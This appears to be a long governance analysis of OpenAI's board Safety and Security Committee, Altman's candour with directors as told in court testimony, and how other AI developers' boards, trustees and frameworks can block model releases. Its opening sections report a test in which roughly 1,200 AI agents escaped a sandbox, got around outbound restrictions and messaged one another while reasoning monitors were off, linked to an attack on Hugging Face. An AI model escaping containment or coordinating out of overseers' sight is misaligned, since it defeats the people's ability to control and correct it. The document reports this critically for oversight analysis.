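OpenAI adopted its stricter rules on internal use voluntarily. Not For Private Gain pointed out that California law allows a penalty of up to $1 million for breaching the Frontier Governance Framework, and called that framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. The state therefore has less to enforce when a model causes harm without leaving the company.

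It is debatable whether either framework covered the July tests. The exception in the newer framework seems to fit, since agents that escape a sandbox are clearly getting around oversight. But OpenAI limits that framework to risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far smaller. Under the older framework, a model at the High threshold for cyberattacks, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, needs protection against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". About 1,200 agents exchanging messages seems large-scale, but OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment.

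OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, lists sandboxes with restricted outbound access among its security measures. Two days earlier, agents had used a flaw to get around those restrictions. If managers showed the framework to the committee that week, members would have read about a protection that had just failed, and only someone who knew about the escape could have told them so.

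### Safety cases before training

Requiring a safety case before a training run or test would make the people who want it to go ahead show, with evidence, that it is safe. A safety case for the 7 July restart would have had to show at least that agents could not reach the internet, that they could not communicate with one another, and that staff would notice an escape. The evidence on the first point might have looked good, because OpenAI's later timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, just after the repairs. An agent succeeded about 35 hours later. The second point would have required the people writing the case to look into the message board that some of their colleagues already knew about. The third was the weakest, because the software that read the agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. A careful reader could have rejected the case on that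 ground alone, without predicting how the agents would get out.

It matters who reads the safety case, because the people best placed to write it usually want the training run to continue, and their managers have a schedule to keep. Committee members do not manage the project, and at least one of them, Paul Christiano, has the technical background to question its argument.

OpenAI also wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory and base them on models' capabilities, its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Such a law could apply to a powerful prototype that its developer never planned to sell, which would fall outside a law triggered by release.

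OpenAI's November account of risk management, which introduced safety cases, leaves the committee's involvement optional. The company did not commit to sending the committee the safety case for a training run or to waiting for the committee's answer before continuing the run.

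## How can a chief executive limit the committee?

No published rule lets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overrule the committee. He can still influence who sits on it, what its members know and what they risk by confronting him. The best evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which former directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board testified in the spring of 2026 that Altman had kept them poorly informed. He denied deceiving them. These directors had all left the board before the committee existed, and no public evidence shows that Altman has misled or obstructed the committee.

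### A seat on the Foundation's board

Altman left the committee in 2024 but still sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which the committee belongs to. OpenAI does not appear to have published who can appoint or remove the committee's members. The written consent of September 2024 may contain the answer, but it is private. Unless it sets a special rule, the full board probably decides, because boards normally appoint and can replace the members of their own committees.

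If so, the members' security depends on how many votes they have. The table assumes that a simple majority decides, every director votes and committee members support one another.

| Date | Foundation directors | Votes needed to remove a committee member | Directors on the committee | Directors outside it, including Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
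| September 2026 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Until July 2026, the directors outside the committee could not have removed one of its members without votes from inside it. David Vélez and Robin Vince then joined the board, giving those outside the committee exactly enough votes, and Christiano's arrival in September did not change that. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this. To remove a member this way, Altman would need all five of the other directors outside the committee to vote with him, and they would have to be willing to expel a colleague for being too careful about safety.

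A vote to replace a committee member might not require notice to the attorneys general. OpenAI promised California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and replacing a member would not change that authority. But if Zico Kolter blocked a launch and was removed soon after, the removal would be hard to hide because OpenAI publicly names him as the committee's chair.

Even without winning any votes, Altman can use his seat on OpenAI's board to hear what other directors think of the committee and put his case to them before the committee decides. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether he has to leave the room when the board discusses the committee.

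### Influence over who becomes a director

Altman once helped a director keep her seat on the board. Shivon Zilis, who served on the nonprofit's board from 2020 to 2023, also worked for two of Elon Musk's companies. She had twins with Musk in 2021 and did not tell OpenAI's board that he was the father. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that other directors had wanted to remove her, but that he and Altman voted to let her stay because they trusted her to keep the conflict with Musk under control (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*).

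That vote shows that a chief executive with a board seat can help decide who oversees him, though he can't necessarily count on the loyalty of the people he supports. Zilis later testified that she had become concerned about Altman's leadership.

The board changed much more after November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and then took him back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, told the court she had been concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Her criticism is weaker now that Kolter and Christiano are on the committee.

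Three of the committee's five members (Kolter, Christiano and Paul Nakasone) joined the board while Altman was a director. OpenAI has not disclosed who proposed them or how Altman voted. A chief executive who wanted a compliant committee would probably not have welcomed Christiano, who publicly warned of catastrophic risk when he joined the board.

The restructuring agreements offer some protection against a chief executive who picks his own overseers, but mostly within the business, OpenAI Group PBC. They require it to have a nominations and governance committee made up only of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that this committee exists, and its point-by-point list of the agreements contains no similar rule for the Foundation's board, from which the Safety and Security Committee draws its members.

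### What directors are told

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2018. She was then "cautiously optimistic" about its structure, which she believed OpenAI had designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure could work only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed. In a video deposition quoted by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

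The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the simplest example. Zilis testified that OpenAI released it without first informing the board. Helen Toner, another director at the time, had already said publicly that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

Neither woman is a neutral witness. Toner voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis has four children with Elon Musk, who was suing Altman, and was once a party to the lawsuit herself. But their account is very likely true, because they were on different sides of OpenAI's earlier quarrels and agree on a fact that would be easy to disprove.

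The omission may have been innocent, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and managers might not have expected it to matter much. The same thing could happen with the present committee, because OpenAI promises to brief members before "major" releases but has not defined "major". Managers who thought ChatGPT was a minor release could have decided in good faith not to brief the committee, which would then have missed one of the company's most important launches.

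#### The safety review before a launch in India

McCauley's second example involved a false statement as well as missing information. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group rather than a committee of directors, reviewed models before launch. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need this review before its launch in India. Her testimony appears in Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article.

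If her account is right, the problem was worse than a missed meeting, because a director who asks about a model's safety review and is told that the lawyers consider it unnecessary has little reason to ask again. The director would have to check with the lawyers to discover that the answer was false. The present committee would face the same difficulty if a chief executive told it that a model fell outside the Preparedness Framework.

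The details of this episode are less certain than those of the ChatGPT story. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also raised a complaint that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through OpenAI's safety review. Press accounts do not explain how that test relates to the launch in India. Readers should therefore treat the episode as McCauley's sworn account rather than an established sequence of events.

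Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance, about the GPT-4 Turbo allegations. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's version of events was correct, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His point is still useful, because a board that waits to see whether an unreviewed model causes harm has stopped supervising the review process.

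#### Altman's answers under oath

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, the same day as Kolter. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that people who had done business with Altman had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that.

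He also denied creating a "toxic culture of lying". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reported him saying of his 2023 dismissal that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board". These answers concern his intentions. In the exchanges the two outlets quoted, he did not say whether he had told directors about ChatGPT before its release, or what the legal department had told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

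Altman's denial is compatible with part of what the former directors described, because a chief executive who is moving fast can leave directors uninformed without meaning to deceive them. The effect on a safety committee may be much the same as deception, since members can't object to a launch they don't know about. McCauley's account of the legal advice is harder to explain as an honest mistake, though Altman could have misheard or misremembered what the lawyers said.

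Two other OpenAI leaders also criticized Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, confirmed he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

Besides her complaints about safety, Zilis said OpenAI's discussions about buying large amounts of power from Helion, a fusion company partly owned by Altman and Brockman, lacked "candor" and "substance". Brockman called the arrangement a non-binding plan for future agreements.

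Altman's lawyers objected to the questioning in a legal brief, according to Tech Brew. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict. The verdict disposed of Musk's claims, but it should not be read as a finding on whether Altman had been candid with his directors.

### Control of the staff who brief directors

The old board had sources of information besides Altman. McCauley said the board's concerns included complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, and Sutskever, a board member, also worked at the company. The present committee has no employee members, so its nearest substitute is meeting with safety staff, whose managers report to the chief executive.

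Managers can affect what directors hear by closing a team. Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which the company dissolved in 2024. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs, but about half of them left, according to her testimony in Sarkari Forms. A committee that wanted their views a year later would have had to find many of them outside OpenAI. Campbell testified for Musk, but she also told the court that his own AI company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, so her testimony is harder to dismiss as partisan.

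A more recent example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any confidential technology.

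Jasmine Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three had broken its policies more than once. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

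The dismissals removed two people with first-hand knowledge of an attack whose investigation the committee was supposed to oversee. No public evidence shows that Altman ordered the dismissals, or that OpenAI meant them to keep anything from the committee. It is unknown whether committee members had spoken to either person, or whether managers told the committee about the dismissals in advance. The committee could interview former employees, though confidentiality agreements might limit what they could say without OpenAI's permission.

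The researchers addressed their letter to the committee, among others, and published it. A chief executive who dismissed them to keep them away from directors would have made their complaints public. Current employees can't publish such a letter unless they are prepared to lose their jobs.

### Making removal too costly

In November 2023, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. McCauley testified that directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees protested, and Altman returned after five days. Even people with doubts about OpenAI's direction backed him. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell signed one because she feared her colleagues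 would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. McCauley and Toner resigned from the board. The board could legally dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, and directors now know that they may lose their own seats if they defy a chief executive.

Dismissing the chief executive would be harder for the committee today than it was for the old board. The board of OpenAI Group PBC chooses him, and only three of its nine directors sit on the committee. If a simple majority decides, those three would need two more votes. The committee's other two members, Kolter and Christiano, could speak at the meeting but not vote. All five could instead act through the Foundation's board, which can remove the PBC's directors and where they would need only one more vote for a majority. But replacing directors to replace a chief executive would be slow, and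 would probably alarm employees and investors at least as much as the events of 2023 did.

A committee can stop a release without dismissing anyone. Employees who would threaten to resign over the loss of a popular chief executive are much less likely to do so over a three-week delay. Members can also request more data before they are sure that anyone has misled them, because asking for it does not accuse anyone. The old board had no recognised procedure for a smaller step like this, and it went from private doubts to dismissal.

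A threat to resign could still matter in a serious dispute. If Altman told the committee that he would leave unless it let a model go ahead, members would have to weigh the damage to OpenAI against the danger to the public. There is no evidence that he has ever made such a threat. The other members can take some reassurance from the fact that D'Angelo helped to dismiss Altman and is still a director almost three years later.

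### The case that the committee is well protected

OpenAI can argue that the present committee is much harder for a chief executive to control than the board of 2023 was. Altman sat on that board and on the first version of the committee, but he has no vote on the committee now. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board, so a chief executive can't offer him a seat there while he holds the job. The chair does have access to the business's board meetings and papers, which gives him some check on what managers tell the committee.

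On safety questions, directors of the business may consider only the mission. This rule weakens the chief executive's most obvious argument for overriding the committee, which is the cost of a delay. It also protects directors who side with the committee, because they can point angry investors to the company's charter. The 2023 board had no agreement of this kind with two states when it had to defend its decision to employees and investors.

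Altman would also find it hard to weaken the committee quietly, since OpenAI has to give California's attorney general advance notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit's board still controls the business, according to California Insider. Kolter, who has used the committee's power, told the same court that it had met no pushback.

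These improvements make a repeat of some past failures less likely. They do more to protect the committee's formal authority than to ensure that members get accurate information, because managers still write most of what the committee and its chair read.

Kolter's testimony has the same limit. He can report how managers responded to the committee's requests, but he could not have known about a problem that managers never mentioned. The directors in 2022 also met no pushback over ChatGPT, because they did not know about the launch and so could not object to it.

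### Applying the past to the present committee

The testimony about missing information covers the years up to November 2023. It shows that several people who worked closely with Altman stopped trusting what he told them, and it makes the account of ChatGPT's launch hard to doubt. The claim that he limits the present committee in the same way is an inference, based on OpenAI having the same chief executive and directors still depending on his managers for most of their information.

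There are reasons to discount that inference. Directors fired Altman once over a lack of candour with them, and he may have become more careful. Kolter and Christiano understand the technology well enough to notice gaps in a technical briefing that other directors might miss. Managers also know that a state attorney general is suing the company and could ask for the committee's papers.

OpenAI has far more money at stake in each launch than it did in 2022, so the temptation to present a model favourably is stronger. Altman's successor would face the same pressure, inherit the same board seat and control over staff, and might brief the committee more or less candidly than he does. A better test of the arrangement is whether members could discover a misleading briefing without trusting the person responsible for it.

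## What do other frontier developers have?

OpenAI appears to be the only large AI developer with a board committee that has a stated power to halt a release. At the other companies, managers decide under the oversight of an ordinary board or, at Anthropic, a board that a group of trustees helps elect. Because the names of these bodies are a poor guide to their powers, it is more useful to compare whether their members are directors or managers, whether they can stop a release or only advise on it, what they learn beforehand, and whether anyone outside management is known to have intervened.

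Any board has some power over releases, because directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft's directors, for example, could hold back a model. OpenAI's committee is unusual because it has a specific power over safety that is written into agreements with two states and that a few directors can use without dismissing anyone.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic gives outsiders an unusual role in its governance through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which began in 2023 with five trustees from AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust is designed so that trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

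The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors. Anthropic planned for the number of directors the Trust could elect to rise in stages, reaching a majority of the board within four years, by the autumn of 2027.

Anthropic's trustees are neither directors nor managers, and their main power, electing directors, is too slow to stop an imminent release. If they learned on Monday that on Friday Anthropic would release a model they considered dangerous, they could call the directors they had already elected, but those directors owe their duties to the company and might disagree. Only a majority of the board could order the chief executive to wait.

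Anthropic's Trust has less power than OpenAI's committee in the short term, but it may have more over several years, because directors it elects could make up most of Anthropic's board and replace the chief executive. Members of OpenAI's committee hold only three of the nine votes on the board that chooses OpenAI's chief executive.

Anthropic's directors probably also have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business, but OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions came from a restructuring that Anthropic never went through.

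### Who can block a Claude release?

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic had implied that it would stop training or deploying models if it could not keep the risks at an acceptable level, but it dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the company reasoned that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that paused alone might only let careless ones take the lead. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless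 of what its rivals do, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, from those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

The old commitment made an exception if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Even with that exception, a director who opposed a launch could argue that Anthropic was about to break its own rule. The director must now argue that the risk is not worth taking, which is a matter of judgement, and the chief executive may judge differently. In version 3.1, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, though there had been little doubt that managers could do so.

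Four parties have a role in these decisions:

| Who | Role | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Runs the company; before the rewrite, made the final decision together with the responsible scaling officer | Yes |
| Responsible scaling officer, a manager | Oversees compliance with the policy | Doubtful since the rewrite, because overseeing compliance does not amount to a veto |
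| Board of directors | Approves some Risk Reports | Yes, through its ordinary authority over management |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves the same Risk Reports, receives briefings and can ask for outside review | Only in some cases, and perhaps too late |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. Williams and Freund explain that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds to that from models already on the market. If three rivals already sell models that can help someone make a chemical weapon, a fourth such model adds little danger, even if the total is high. A company that wants to launch has an incentive to accept this argument, so it makes sense for people outside management to check it.

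This approval is the closest thing the Trust has to a veto, but it is limited. Managers write the report, and the approval does not apply if they argue that the total risk is low without comparing Claude with rival models. The approval may also come after a model's release, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and they cover models already on sale. A model released in March might not appear in one until June. Anthropic has since refined its rules for updates on individual models between reports, which may narrow that gap. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic published nine versions of it in less than three years.

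Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic could require "board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level", which they considered an easy way to make the company more accountable. Their proposal strongly suggests that version 3.0 had no such rule, and none appears in Anthropic's (2026) online summary of changes up to May 2026. On this evidence, neither the board nor the Trust has to approve each release, and the chief executive can launch most models without asking either.

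In one passage of version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers limit the ability of all employees, including the chief executive, to get around the rules on using models inside the company. This would guard against someone using a powerful model for their own ends. The recommendation does not concern releases, and it is one of those Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

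### What the trustees are told

The Trust's rights to information are stronger than its power to act on it. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly. That version also lets trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. OpenAI's committee has no comparable published right.

The change matters because outside review was otherwise rare. Under version 3.0, it was compulsory only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had also removed a significant amount from the published report. The first condition, as version 3.4 defines it, requires either that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automated research. Trustees can now ask for a review long before either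 happens.

Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it decides they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A trustee could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model that the company never meant to sell.

Several other rules make it harder for managers to leave something out of a report. Employees with regular clearance can read the unredacted reports, so an engineer who knows that a test failed can check whether the report mentions it. Staff can report possible violations anonymously and, since February 2026, can make informal inquiries without filing a complaint. An outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

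In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but it was assessing its own lapses. Williams and Freund have the same reservation about the current system, in which Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

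The trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a promised annual series on how well the company is serving its charter, ends with a commentary from the Trust. A yearly commentary would not help stop an imminent launch, but trustees who felt ignored could use it to say so in a document that investors and journalists read.

### Has anyone outside management stopped a Claude release?

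Anthropic has delayed models for the sake of safety, but no delay is known to have come from its board or its trustees.

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode by listing costly things the company had done. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list included delaying Mythos, one of the company's most powerful models. Calvin's less flattering list included Anthropic's abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and its comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that sincerely believes this always has a reason to release its next model, and an outside check would be most useful in that situation.

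The second delay was bigger. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* instead reported that the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei was not satisfied with progress by then. He called it a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards, and was moving dozens of employees from developing new models to security, monitoring and safeguards.

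The difference between the two descriptions matters for comparison with OpenAI, because pausing releases holds back a finished product, whereas postponing pre-training delays a model that does not yet exist. If HuffPost Greece is right about the details, Anthropic stopped work at a stage where OpenAI's committee may have no power to intervene.

The chief executive announced the decision in an essay, but who made it is less clear. The essay is consistent with management deciding alone, and also with directors or trustees pressing for a pause and letting him take the credit. It is similarly unclear who made OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

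The pause also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. Its *Announcements* page dates the release of its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to 9 November and the start of its investor roadshow to the next day. Anthropic therefore had new products on sale before it paused, so the delay presumably hurt it less than one in October would have.

Investors do not seem to have minded. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent, at $99. This is some evidence against the fear that investors will punish a newly listed company for any delay. But it is one day's price, and investors may have been responding to other news. A six-week pause announced by a popular chief executive is also easier to forgive than an open-ended halt imposed on him by his board.

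Anthropic's share offering has made its governance easier to inspect, because American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their boards. A safety committee of Anthropic's board would resemble OpenAI's only if it had power over releases. According to Williams and Freund, the Responsible Scaling Policy assigns approvals to the whole board and the Trust. They mention no such committee.

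### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that these four companies published in 2025 put managers in charge of releases. Companies revise such documents often, so the details may have changed.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had the strictest written procedure. It tests models against "critical capability levels", roughly equivalent to OpenAI's thresholds. If a model reached one, Google DeepMind would not make it generally available until an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. This is close to an approval right, but the bodies it had in mind were company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, made up of people who work for the company that wants to launch the model.

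Under its framework, Microsoft left the final decision on deployment to its executive officers or their delegates. Staff would give them a recommendation on whether to deploy and the results of tests from before and after the safeguards were in place. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, whose subjects include responsible AI, gives guidance to the board and management, but it was not involved in the framework's release procedure.

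At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the votes that elect Meta's board, so he could replace any director who overruled that team to stop a model he wanted to release. The board can therefore delay a release he wants only as long as he tolerates it. Anthropic's directors do not face this obstacle.

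xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to name "risk owners", employees who would each be responsible for reducing a particular risk. Giving one person responsibility for a danger is good practice, because it prevents everyone from assuming that a colleague is dealing with it. It does not create anyone who can tell Musk to wait.

### G42's "board" of four executives

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that reviews safety procedures and risk assessments for the company's most advanced models. Its members are four executives (the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel), although the name would probably suggest directors.

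The body is much more like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI once used the word "board" in the same way, for its internal Deployment Safety Board. A quick way to tell a board committee from an internal group is by who can dismiss its members. Shareholders, trustees or a parent organisation remove directors, but a chief executive can usually remove a head of technology risk.

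The four executives work at G42 every day, can meet within the hour and know which tests their colleagues skipped. Part-time directors would struggle to match any of this. But the executives cannot easily refuse their own superiors, and renaming their group would not change that.

### How did the frameworks score in December 2025?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of companies' written commitments. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

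The criteria fall into four groups, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the process. Stelling and colleagues divided governance, the group that bears on who can stop a release, into six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. They therefore assessed directors separately from managers, and a company could not make up for saying nothing about its board by describing its internal councils at length.

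Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This hypothetical company scored 75 percent for governance, while the median real one scored 20 percent. That 55-point gap was the widest among the four groups of criteria. In risk analysis, even the hypothetical company scored only 39 percent. They suggest the reason may be that nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks, whereas other industries worked out long ago how to govern dangerous products. If so, companies can't easily blame weak governance on a lack of known methods.

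The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, presumably for its responsible scaling officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own procedures.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps, including pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. This finding is more informative about power over releases than any of the percentages. If a framework does not identify who can block a release, employees with doubts about a model do not know whom to persuade. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards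 fall across the industry while each company truthfully reports that it is no worse than the rest.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A company can score zero because its documents omit a role that someone there actually holds. The grades are also a year old and predate two changes at Anthropic: the removal of its pause commitment, which would presumably have lowered its score, and the Trust's new powers over outside review, which might have raised it.

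### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and G42 did not sign. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* set out the four layers of control that each company accepted:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
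2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults repaired.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the process and receives reports from the internal and external checkers.

According to IANS, the committee must also "ensure that identified problems are addressed". Neither IANS's summary nor Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the power to delay a release among the committee's functions.

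Google's committee could argue that it needs the power to delay a launch. Suppose an auditor tells the committee, three days before a launch, that the company's monitoring misses a model's attempts to break into outside systems. The committee must ensure that Google fixes the fault, and the surest way is to hold the launch until it does. But Google could also launch on schedule, fix the monitoring later and say that it had kept its word. OpenAI's committee doesn't need to make this argument because it already has the power to delay a release.

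The accord could give directors two things that OpenAI's committee is not known to have. An outside auditor would report directly to a company's board committee, so the committee would not have to rely on managers' summaries of the findings. The reports should also cover models that have not been released and may never be, because the controls apply during training as well as deployment. The quality of the reports will depend on whom the companies hire. Business Standard noted that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

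Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Its text leaves open whether the government should later "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that never forms a committee risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but not a fine.

The first deadlines came at a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. The wording on directors was softer, since the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. The auditor could therefore work for a month before the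 committee that should receive its reports has met. Reviewing compliance is also a smaller task than overseeing the controls themselves. Members could spend their first meeting confirming that the team exists and the auditor has a contract, without discussing any models.

Reuters' report of the meeting does not identify any committee that a signatory had already formed or chosen for the purpose. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an obvious candidate, but it belongs to the Foundation's board, and OpenAI might prefer to use directors of the business. OpenAI would then have two board safety committees, one with the power to halt a release and one without, and managers would have some choice about which to consult first.

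xAI's position is also odd. Musk signed the accord as the founder of xAI, but the White House's list of companies at the December meeting had SpaceX, his rocket company, in its place. If SpaceX now answers for xAI's promises, the committee may have to come from the board of a company whose directors also oversee rockets and satellites.

### The developers compared

The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks. The last column includes only interventions by directors or trustees, since managers routinely delay products for their own reasons.

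| Developer and body | Directors or managers? | Power over a release | What it learns beforehand | Known intervention by directors or trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the Foundation, some of whom also sit on the business's board | Can require a delay or halt | Management briefings, technical reports, meetings with staff | Two formal requests for delay, according to its chair's testimony |
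| Anthropic: board | Directors | Ordinary authority over management; must approve Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk | Those Risk Reports, at least | None known |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neither; trustees who elect directors | The same approval of some Risk Reports, possibly after release | Regular briefings; outside reviews on request | None known |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Managers and staff | Must find the safety case adequate if a model reaches a critical capability level | The safety case | None known |
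| Microsoft: executive officers or delegates | Managers | Make the final decision | Test results and a staff recommendation | None known |
| Meta: leadership team | Managers | Can approve, ask for more tests or require safeguards | Assessment of the remaining risk | None known |
| xAI: risk owners | Employees | None stated | Depends on the risk each one handles | None known |
| G42: Frontier AI Governance Board | Four executives | Reviews safety decisions; a veto is uncertain | Safety procedures and risk assessments | None known |
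| Accord signatories: independent board committees | Directors | No power to delay in published accounts of the accord | Reports from internal and external checkers | None; first meetings due by 31 January 2027 |

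## What do board safety committees in other industries show?

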